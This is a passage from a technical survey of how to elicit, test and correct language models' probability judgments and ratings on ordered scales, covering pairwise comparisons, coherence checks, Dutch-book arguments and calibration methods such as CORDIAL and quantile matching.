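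The ratios between the scores of 12, 4 and 1 reflect how easily judges tell the incidents apart, not how much worse one was than another. A careful judge will always call a loss of $1,001 worse than a loss of $1,000, so the best-fitting ratio of those two scores is infinite. The scores also don't show how bad any of the incidents was. X, Y and Z could be three kitchen accidents or three industrial disasters, and multiplying every score by 100 would change no prediction.

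A scale built from comparisons therefore needs anchors from outside. The evaluator can include reference incidents whose levels experts have already agreed on, and then see which of them a new incident beats. For probabilities, the evaluator needs cases with known outcomes, to find how often events with a given score actually happen. (The same few labelled cases can also calibrate ordinary ratings.)

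### Relative and stated confidence

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) tested whether models are better at comparing their confidence than at stating it. The researchers gave five models released in 2023 and 2024 multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets, 250 from each. In the first condition, a model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. In the second, the evaluator asked 15 times and combined the answers and confidences. In the third, the model saw two questions with its own answers and chose the one it was more confident about. Each question was compared with up to 15 randomly chosen others, and the researchers turned the choices into scores with Bradley–Terry, Elo or the related method TrueSkill.

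They measured a model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every share of questions one might keep. The table shows the percentage-point gain from comparisons, using the best of the three scoring methods for each model.

| Model | Gain over one stated confidence | Gain over 15 repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
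| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Comparisons clearly beat a single stated confidence, but for three of the five models most of that advantage disappeared when stated confidence used the same number of calls. With five calls per question, comparisons beat repeated statements by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing made it slightly worse. Hiding GPT-4o's own answers from it reduced its average from 87.2% to 81.9%, so much of the information came from the answers and not just the difficulty of the questions.

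The measure depends only on the order of the questions, so the experiment shows better rankings but doesn't show whether the probabilities are better. The researchers rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so the lowest-ranked question gets a confidence of 0 even if the model answered everything correctly.

### Ratings and comparisons of climate reports

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings against pairwise comparisons on what 1,416 European companies wrote about their emission targets. Of these companies, 147 were on the "A-List" of leaders kept by CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. For the comparisons, the model judged each text against 24 random others, and the score was the text's expected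 share of wins. To limit the cost, the researchers ran the comparisons only for the A-List companies and 147 others.

The two scores were strongly related (r² = 0.70). Whether comparisons separated the A-List from the rest better than ratings did depends on the measure, although the researchers concluded that they did. On the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, comparisons scored 0.31 and the best ratings 0.18. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which depends only on the order of the companies, the best ratings scored 0.460 and the best comparisons 0.451. Ratings bunched around 3 and 4, while win rates from the comparisons spread over the whole range, which increases the earth mover's distance without improving the order.

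Chuang and colleagues also had a model rewrite 100 weaker reports to look greener. When the model was allowed to invent achievements, the gap between these reports and the A-List fell from 0.17 to 0.02 on ratings and from 0.24 to 0.08 on comparisons. Both gaps shrank by about the same amount, but the gap on comparisons was larger to begin with, and a third of it remained.

They point out a drawback of comparisons for any scale used over several years. The median text always wins about half its comparisons, so the typical score would stay at 50 even if every company improved. Similarly, a ranking within each year would not show incidents becoming steadily more severe.

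### Comparisons as a check on severity levels

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) assigned severity levels by rating and then used comparisons to check them. CAPSafe tests whether language models can plan household tasks safely, and it covers 41 causes of hazard, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of every cause from 1 to 10, and their rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.94). The researchers averaged the two ratings and divided the scale at 4, 7 and 8.5 into low, moderate, high and severe levels.

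They then sampled 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, five for each of the six combinations of levels, and asked three colleagues which hazard in each pair was worse. The majority agreed with the assigned levels in 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%). GPT-5.2 judged every possible pair from different levels and agreed in 84%. Because the colleagues judged only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 79% to 98%, so the data do not show that people agreed with the levels more often than GPT-5.2 did.

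This check supports the order of the levels but not the boundaries between them. If the two models had rated every hazard three points too high, the judges would have made the same choices. The boundaries matter because Farag and colleagues report results by level. For example, they found that models recognised hazards at the severe level well but missed more at the high level. Moving the 8.5 cut-point could change that finding.

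### Scoring answers alone, in pairs and in groups

A test on newer models suggests that showing a model cases side by side helps even when it still gives each one a number. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B produce 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. To pick a correct solution, each model then scored its own solutions alone, in pairs of similar quality, or in random groups of four.

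On mathematics and puzzles, the best accuracy with random groups was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with the better of the other two methods. Random groups also matched that method's best result at 17% to 41% lower cost. On coding problems, all three methods reached similar accuracy. Groups of eight increased systematic errors on these problems, so larger groups were not always better.

More calls help only if the model usually prefers the correct solution. Averaging many comparisons almost always gives the right order if the model prefers the incorrect solution in 30% of them, but almost always gives the wrong order if it does so in 70%. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with unlimited calls, such consistent mistakes would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even the random groups averaged 14.3 points below the accuracy of perfect selection.

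### Which format to use and what it costs

The formats differ greatly in the number of calls they need. The table shows the cost of assessing 250 cases.

| Format | Calls | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| One stated distribution per case | 250 | Probabilities for every level |
| One ranking of the levels per case | 250 | The order of the levels only |
| Random groups of four, three rounds | 189 | Scores, averaged over three rounds |
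| Ten reference cases, one comparison with each | 2,500 | A position among known cases |
| 15 comparisons per case | 3,750 | An order of the cases |
| Every pair once | 31,125 | A fuller order of the cases |

Comparing each of the 1,416 companies in the climate study with 24 others would have taken 33,984 calls, while the ratings took 1,416. Each comparison prompt is also longer because it contains at least two cases, so counting calls understates the compute that comparisons need.

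There is little reason to ask a language model to rank the levels of one question, because it can give a full distribution in the same single call, and the ranking follows from that distribution. Ranking is more useful with people who refuse to give numbers. A few comparisons with coin tosses can then turn their ranking into rough probabilities.

Comparing cases with each other is worth the effort when only their order matters, for instance when a team can investigate 20 of 250 incidents and wants the worst ones. Comparisons also cancel out a judge's general strictness or leniency, which affects both cases equally. Probabilities are necessary for deciding whether a risk justifies the price of a precaution, because even the case ranked first of 250 can carry too little risk to justify it.

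## Tests of whether models' probabilities fit together

An evaluator can ask about one severity scale in several ways: for the probability of each level, for the exceedance probability at each cut-point, or for the probability of a group of levels. If the answers contradict one another, a decision about a precaution depends on which question the evaluator happened to ask. Coherent answers all fit a single distribution, and on an ordered scale this sets five requirements:

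- The level probabilities sum to 1.
- Exceedance probabilities never rise as the threshold rises, because any harm worse than severe is also worse than substantial.
- The two kinds of answer agree. Forecast A gives severe harm 0.15 and catastrophe 0.05, so its probability of anything worse than substantial harm must be 0.20.
- Merging two levels adds their probabilities. If the evaluator combines minor and substantial harm into one level, A must give it 0.60 and leave the rest unchanged. (People tend to break this requirement because they lean towards equal shares for each listed category.)
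- Reversing or relabelling the scale changes nothing. Catastrophe keeps its 5% whether it comes first or last, and whether its label is 5, 1 or E.

These requirements are hardest to meet when each question goes to the model in a separate call, because the model has no access to its other answers. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the laws of probability alone don't require answers from separate calls to agree. Agreement is needed for a practical reason, since without it the numbers depend on the wording and an evaluator can't treat them as the model's estimate.

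### Repairing contradictory answers

Suppose a model is asked separately whether harm will be worse than level 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.30. The last two contradict each other because they imply that severe harm (level 4) has a probability of 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05. The simplest repair replaces both with their average, 0.275. Levels 1 to 5 then have probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.225, 0 and 0.275.

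| Harm that occurs | RPS of the original answers | RPS of the repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1.043 | 1.041 |
| Minor | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Substantial | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Severe | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| Catastrophic | 1.343 | 1.341 |

The repaired answers score better whichever level occurs. If averaging one pair creates a new contradiction, the evaluator includes more neighboring answers in the average. With answers of 0.80, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.30, averaging the last two gives 0.275, which is above 0.26, so the last three all become 0.27.

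Averaging removes the contradiction but doesn't show which answer was wrong. If forecast A is the true distribution, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the averaged estimate of 27.5% is more than five times that.

### De Finetti's argument

The repair works for a geometric reason. The four exceedance answers are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, from (0, 0, 0, 0) for negligible harm and (1, 0, 0, 0) for minor harm up to (1, 1, 1, 1) for a catastrophe. The RPS is the squared distance from the answers to the point for the outcome that occurs. Coherent answers are averages of the five outcome points, weighted by their probabilities, so they fill a solid shape with those points as its corners.

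The last two answers are enough to show this in two dimensions. Their outcome points are (1, 1) for a catastrophe, (1, 0) for severe harm and (0, 0) for anything milder, which form a triangle. The original pair, (0.25, 0.30), lies just outside the triangle's slanted side, and the repair moves it to the nearest point on that side, (0.275, 0.275). Because the move meets the side at a right angle, the squared distance to each end of the side falls by the square of the move, 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125, by Pythagoras' theorem. The third corner, (1, 0), is on the far side of the slanted line, so its squared distance falls by more, 0.05125. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions.

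De Finetti made this argument for squared errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over yes/no questions, as the RPS and the cumulative log score do. Any incoherent set of answers can be replaced with a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, but a coherent set has no such replacement. Under the cumulative log score, the same construction replaces both 0.25 and 0.30 with 0.274, instead of the 0.275 that squared errors give.

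De Finetti also put the argument in terms of bets. Someone could use the model's probabilities as prices, buying a ticket from it for $0.25 that pays $1 if the harm is severe or worse, and selling it a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if the harm is catastrophic. The bettor gains $1.05 if the harm is severe but not catastrophic, and $0.05 otherwise. The guaranteed gain is $0.05 on total stakes of $2, or $0.025 per dollar. The repair also moved each answer by 0.025.

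The guaranteed improvement in the RPS is small, at 0.00125 in four of the five cases. Incoherence therefore matters less because it worsens the score than because it suggests that an estimate depends on how the evaluator asked for it.

### Pairs of events and nested claims

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of future events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. For each pair, A and B, they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both and of at least one. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums were further from zero when they had more positive than negative terms, as they are with people's answers. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model's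 probabilities were coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that something pulls every answer part of the way towards one half. Answers distorted in this way can pass some checks and fail others, so one check is not enough. If each answer for forecast A moves a tenth of the way, separate questions about the five levels give 0.23, 0.32, 0.32, 0.185 and 0.095, which sum to 1.15. The exceedance answers become 0.77, 0.50, 0.23 and 0.095, which still fall as they should. But the chance of severe or worse harm is 0.28 according to the level answers and 0.23 according to the exceedance answers. The answers to any yes/no question and its negation would still sum to exactly 1.

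Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested nested claims, where one claim implies another, as "catastrophic" implies "severe or worse". They built 517 uncertain claims, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version, and tested seven models on up to 400 of them. When asked directly, the models gave the specific version a lower probability than the original in 58% of cases, and the general version a higher one in 72%. GPT-4o's rates were 66% and 74%, which rose to 76% and 83% when its token probabilities were used instead. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average.

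These figures probably overstate the problem for a severity scale. Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, but equal exceedance probabilities are coherent, and models that use a few round numbers often give tied answers. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all are now old.

### Separate labels, and the case of GPT-5

The September 2026 study *Beyond Calibration* tested more of the requirements, though on labels without an order. Its 160 items were either sentence pairs or medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For each item, the models received ten questions: three about each label (whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did) and one about which label was right. The models were Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language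 model whose token probabilities the researchers read.

| Check | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the total for "X" and "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average gap between "Y or Z" and Y plus Z | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Narrower statement more than 0.05 above a broader one | 8.4% of checks | 14.5% of checks |
| Average gap between the yes/no and multiple-choice answers | 0.091 | 0.131 |

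Jev did much better than Qwen on negation but only slightly better on merging labels. Random variation between calls explains only about a fifth of Jev's gap on negation. Qwen's gap on negation fell from 0.293 to 0.122 when it stated its probabilities. Rescaling the three yes/no answers to sum to 1 did not make them match the multiple-choice answers for either model, so an evaluator should not mix the two formats in one decision.

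Larger models may do better, and *Beyond Calibration* cites GPT-5's almost perfect totals for an event and its negation as a sign of this, though the original experiment is less reassuring. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 78 questions about which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US election. They repeated the session 553 times, each time assigning the model the age, gender, education and home state of one person who had answered the same questions. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.25 for people.

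But 18.8% of GPT-5's probabilities for two results together were higher than its probability for one of them alone, and 18.7% of its probabilities for either of two results were lower than its probability for one of them alone. People made these errors in 58.5% and 57.5% of cases, respectively. The design also made the totals easy to get right, because GPT-5 answered the six single-state questions first and could see its last seven questions and answers, so the matching answer was always in view.

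In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. The two chances should add up to 100%, but newer models' totals were much further off than older models'. The average total was 110% for GPT-5.4, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. All the models answered consistently when the scenario stated the rate of success. Cho and Koshiyama interpret totals above 100% as optimism, but overstating the chance of failure raises the total just as much as overstating the chance of success.

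### Ranges of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran the closest test to one on a severity scale in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, divided into four ordered ranges. For each of 100 pairs of stock and date, they asked 14 questions in separate sessions, one for each range and each combination of ranges. In one of the worse cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain and 0.8167 to either one, which should have been their sum, 0.7833.

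Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the odds implied by a model's answers. This equals the largest change to any answer when the answers are made coherent with as little change as possible. The average was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, fell in between. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

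In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, answers became less coherent when the prompt included a user's note saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%", an irrelevant remark about having had coffee, or the company's name. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of them were identical across five attempts. Asking all 14 questions in a single query reduced the incoherence to about the level of rounding error.

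Asking for the whole distribution in a single query is therefore an easy safeguard, but it doesn't work for every system. Jev's gap on negation was 0.064 whether the ten questions were asked together or separately. A single query also doesn't show whether the model would give the same distribution if the wording changed.

### Reversing the scale

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether models' answers change when the numbering of a scale is reversed. Models rated the sentiment of 200 film reviews from 1 to 5 twice, once with 5 as very positive and once with 5 as very negative. The prompt included 25 labelled examples, numbered to match, and the models were set to pick their most probable answer. After converting the answers to the same scale, they found that between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama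 4 Maverick) of the labels differed between the two runs.

At a more random setting, some labels change even when the prompt does not. For six of the ten models, reversal changed significantly more labels than repeating the same prompt did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reversal changed 10.5% of labels and repetition changed none, while for DeepSeek V4 Flash the figures were 14.5% and 13%. In further experiments, using fewer levels improved accuracy and stability.

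The models gave single labels, so the experiment doesn't show how far their probabilities moved. A model that gives nearly equal probability to "positive" and "very positive" can switch labels after a tiny shift, and a confident model can keep the same label even when its probabilities change a lot.

### Probabilities from a model's internal states

A model might give incoherent answers because it expresses a coherent estimate badly. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for probabilities inside 12 open-weight models. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate the probability that it treated a statement as true, false or neither. The statements were about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and they also tested conditional versions of the form "Given x, P".

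Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment needed to reach it was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. The classifiers may have caused some of the inconsistency. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs that held up less well when conditioned on other statements also moved more when a user challenged them.

### What is still untested on severity scales

None of these experiments included questions about how severe a harm would be, so none tested any of the five requirements on a severity scale. The stock-return questions involve three of the requirements (totals, falling exceedance probabilities and merging) on a scale with a natural order, but the single measure of incoherence doesn't show which of the three a model broke. Only *Beyond Calibration* directly compared separate yes/no answers with a distribution over the same options, and its labels had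 no order. The reversal experiment used an ordered scale but not probabilities.

The missing test would take only 12 calls for one incident and a five-level scale. An evaluator could ask five questions about individual levels, four about exceedance, and three for the full distribution, once in the normal order, once in reverse order and once with two levels merged. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the incident turned out.

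### Coherent answers that contain no information

Coherence only compares a forecaster's answers with one another, so a forecaster can be coherent while ignoring the event it is asked about. It meets all five requirements if it gives every level a probability of 0.20, and adds those probabilities when levels merge, for both a kitchen accident and a reactor fault. It also meets them if it always says a catastrophe is certain. Calibration alone doesn't solve this. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

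Extreme answers can also hide incoherence. Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking questions that require two steps, then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only the second. Confidence should not fall when the question gets easier. The model's stated confidence fell in 4.9% of cases, mostly because it was close to 100% both times. Confidence measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers fell in 31% of cases, though some of those drops may be due to chance because there were so few samples.

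If A is the true distribution, the contradictory answers of 0.80, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.30 have an expected RPS of 0.683. This is still better than the 0.690 for a coherent forecast without information, which puts 0.20 on every level, and the 2.45 for certainty of a catastrophe. Repairing the answers lowers their expected RPS to 0.674, and reporting A would lower it to 0.618.

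## Ratings on ordered scales checked against known answers

A model's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so an evaluator also needs cases with known answers. Rating tasks are an easy source of many such cases. The model reads a text and places it on an ordered scale, and the evaluator compares its answer with a human label for the same text, such as the star rating on a customer's review.

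A human label is a weaker standard than an outcome because people disagree. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a project that collected 100 new annotations for each sentence pair in a selected set. The new majority label differed from the original one for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from another. For texts like these, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one level is overconfident even when that level matches the original label.

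### Four typical distortions

The simplest distortion is near-certainty. Suppose a model gives its chosen level a probability of 0.95 and each neighbouring level 0.02, but is right only 70% of the time and otherwise misses by one level. Its average log score is 1.21, where lower is better. If it gave that level 0.70 and each neighbour 0.15, the average would be 0.82 with the same ratings.

The other distortions affect the ratings themselves. The table shows the average rating that a model with each distortion might give to texts whose true levels are 1 to 5.

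| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset, one level too low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Compressed scale | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Stretched scale | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Drift to the middle | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Drift to the middle affects only the ends of the scale, but it is harder to undo than compression, which shortens every step. The model in the last row gives a 2 to texts at both level 1 and level 2, so no later adjustment of its ratings can separate them. The probabilities it assigns to each level might still differ between the two groups, which is a reason to collect them.

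### Near-certainty and offsets in four open models

Wang, Wang and Halgamuge measured these distortions and corrected them with very few labels in *CORDIAL* (2026). They tested four open-weight models from 2024: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews of music, beauty products and software. They also rated the sentiment of transcribed video segments on a seven-level scale, where the label was a rounded average of human ratings. The researchers read the probabilities from the models' tokens.

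The top option received an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96. The main model, Qwen2.5 7B, was right on 75% of music reviews, 68% of software reviews, 66% of beauty reviews and 32% of transcript segments. Customers tended to give more stars than the model predicted (an offset), while the speakers' sentiment was closer to neutral than the model's ratings (a stretched scale).

A common correction uses a single reliability number β, the weight given to the model:

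corrected forecast = β × model's distribution + (1 − β) × past label frequencies.

This correction cannot fix an offset. Suppose the model is certain of 3 stars for reviews that usually have 4, and past reviews had 1 to 5 stars with frequencies of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. With β = 0.6, the corrected forecast gives 3 stars a probability of 0.68 and 4 stars only 0.10. No value of β gives 4 stars more than 0.25, the probability from ignoring the model, even though a 3 from this model is strong evidence for 4 stars.

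### The five-parameter correction

CORDIAL uses five numbers, each with a separate job. The example below starts from a model that is nearly certain of level 3.

1. The temperature flattens the distribution. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to one.
2. The offset moves every level up or down by the same amount. Here it is one level up.
3. The gain stretches or contracts the scale. Here it is 1, which leaves the scale unchanged.
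4. The concentration replaces each moved level with a bell-shaped spread over its neighbours. With a concentration of 1, a level one step from the centre gets e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 times the weight of the centre, and a level two steps away gets e^(−4) ≈ 0.02 times.
5. The strength is the weight given to this result, with the rest going to the past label frequencies. Here it is 0.9.

| Stage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
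|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's distribution | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.950 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| After the temperature | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.724 | 0.124 | 0.023 |
| After offset, gain and concentration | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.218 | 0.469 | 0.265 |
| After mixing with past frequencies | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.216 | 0.447 | 0.273 |

If the true label is 4, the correction improves the log score from 3.58 to 0.81 and the RPS from 0.943 to 0.157. If the true label is 3, as the model predicted, the correction worsens the RPS from 0.001 to 0.598. An offset therefore helps only if the model tends to err in one direction, which has to be established from the labelled texts.

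With 20 labels, many sets of five numbers fit about equally well, so CORDIAL averages the predictions of 300 plausible sets, starting from the assumption that the offset is probably near 0 and the gain near 1. Averaging improved the log score by up to 0.134 with ten or fewer labels, but did not improve it with 100 or more. A second version of the correction uses only the model's average level, which suits labels that are also averages. The final forecast combines both versions with three standard corrections, weighting each by how well it predicts labels held back from fitting.

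The correction also keeps readings in order, so a higher reading from the model generally can't become a lower forecast. More flexible methods lack this safeguard. When fitted to 20 labels, two such methods, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration, clearly reversed some neighbouring levels in 45% to 80% of fits, while CORDIAL did so in at most 10%.

### What 20 labels achieve

The table gives the main model's average log scores with each correction fitted to 20 labelled texts. The researchers raised any probability below 0.0001 to that value to avoid infinite penalties.

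| Forecast | Music | Beauty | Software | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every level | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.946 |
| Model without correction | 1.339 | 2.052 | 2.093 | 5.806 |
| Temperature only | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 1.682 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 1.181 | 1.308 | 2.020 |
| Three standard corrections combined | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.742 | 1.383 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.596 | 0.718 | 1.330 |

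On three of the four tasks, the uncorrected model did worse than a forecaster who knew nothing. Its near-certain predictions caused most of the excess error, since adjusting the temperature alone removed most of it. Compared with the three standard corrections combined, CORDIAL improved the log score by 0.024 to 0.057 and the RPS by 0.008 to 0.017, with about the same accuracy. The gains were modest, but the combined corrections needed 28 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL's result with 20.

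With 5 to 100 labels, CORDIAL had the best log score in 76 of 80 settings across the four models. Dirichlet calibration needs more data because it has 30 parameters on a five-level scale and 56 on a seven-level one. For the main model, it overtook CORDIAL somewhere between 500 and 2,000 labels. Putting the labelled texts into the prompt as examples gave similar accuracy but log scores 2.3 to 3.3 times as high (lower is better).

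The comparison has no baseline that always reports the label frequencies, so it doesn't show how much the model's reading adds to them. Newer models may also need different corrections.

People also differ in how they use the scale. Wang and colleagues let the forecast shift by a different amount for each reviewer or speaker. This improved the log score by a further 0.044 to 0.100 once they had at least 11 earlier texts from the same person.

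### Matching a judge's ratings to human ratings

Many evaluators have only a single rating per text from an LLM judge, a model that grades the answers of other models. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, correct such ratings by matching the share of texts at or below each level. Suppose a judge and human raters have both rated 100 texts:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
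|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: texts at or below this level | 2 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| Humans: texts at or below this level | 10 | 30 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| Corrected value of the judge's rating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The judge rated 75 texts at level 4 or lower, and the humans rated 75 at level 3 or lower, so a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. The method uses the whole set of ratings without comparing the two ratings of the same text. It also can't split a group of equal ratings, so all 25 texts that the judge rated 5 keep that rating, although the humans gave only five texts a 5.

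Subasic and colleagues tested 17 corrections on GPT-5, Kimi K3 (an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters) and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The models rated texts from five datasets, including summaries, conversations and answers to instructions, on five-level scales. On texts not used for fitting, quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 levels, and raised exact agreement with the human rating by 31%, to 55% of texts. It came first in pairwise comparisons with the other methods, although some did slightly better on single measures, such as median error, where the lowest was 0.52.

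A variant that used the judge's whole probability distribution for each text brought the overall spread of ratings slightly closer to that of the human ratings (a gap of 0.24 levels instead of 0.26). It didn't reduce the error on individual texts, and it took about 50 times as long to run.

Few labels were enough here as well, since methods that fit all their labels at once improved by only 4.3% with ten times as many. The exception was BiGGen Bench, a dataset whose grading instructions differ for every item. No method worked well there, probably because one correction cannot fit many different scales. On average over the methods, correction closed 84% of GPT-OSS-20B's gap in error to GPT-5, but the gap widened for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B.

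### Why the order of the texts did not improve

The median rank correlation between judges and humans was 0.494 both before and after correction. If the corrected rating never falls as the original rating rises, correction can't reverse the order of any two texts. In the example, when the judge gives a poor answer a 4 and a good one a 3, the corrected ratings are 3 and 2, so the poor answer still ranks higher. Merging two levels can create ties, which can change the correlation slightly. The median was also unchanged for methods that could in principle reorder texts.

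Changing the order requires information beyond the rating itself, which Lyu and colleagues looked for inside the models. Their method adds a small correction to a model's internal activity at one layer and trains it on individual human ratings, using the RPS for ordered scales. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. It also reduced the average distance between the model's distributions and the human ones from 0.565 to 0.352 over 14 benchmarks. The best method that corrected only the outputs reduced this distance to 0.377, so most of the improvement in matching the distribution of human ratings did not require access to the model's internals.

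Correcting the scale can still change conclusions about the systems under test. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges graded diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. Fitting a rising step function to 300 of the panel's scores of model diagnoses removed the average offset and shrank the difference between the best and worst diagnosing models from 29% to 13%. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses 32 human-scored conversations, a compromise between noise and labelling cost.

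### Drift to the middle in clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock face showing a given time and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

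GPT-5 was within one level of the human score on 92% of drawings, about the same as an image model trained on such drawings (91%). But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they scored 5. The Gemini and Claude models showed the same pattern more strongly.

Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a rater who misjudges a true 0 can only score it too high. But the same limit applied to the trained model, and 26% of its ratings were errors towards the middle, compared with 34% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did use the top score, but often for the wrong drawings. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4.

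Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on items with a true score of 5 from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on true 0s. Removing the medical terms lowered its accuracy on true 5s to 5%. The models gave only single scores, so the experiment can't show whether a model that answered 4 was sure of it or thought 5 was almost as likely.

### Offsets and screening for depression

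An offset matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats, transcript versions and ways of calculating a score. Each rated 189 interviews with participants who had filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more counts as a positive screen, and 30% of participants reached that threshold.

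Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked participants about equally well in their typical set-ups. Both scored a randomly chosen person with a positive screen higher than one without in about 80% of comparisons. But in a group of 100 people with 30 positive screens, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the positive screens. Mistral would flag 80 and miss one, but 51 of the 80 would have screened negative. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of average over-rating led a rater to flag about 13 more people in 100.

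Small format changes had similar effects. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", would not affect a coherent rater, but it changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85.

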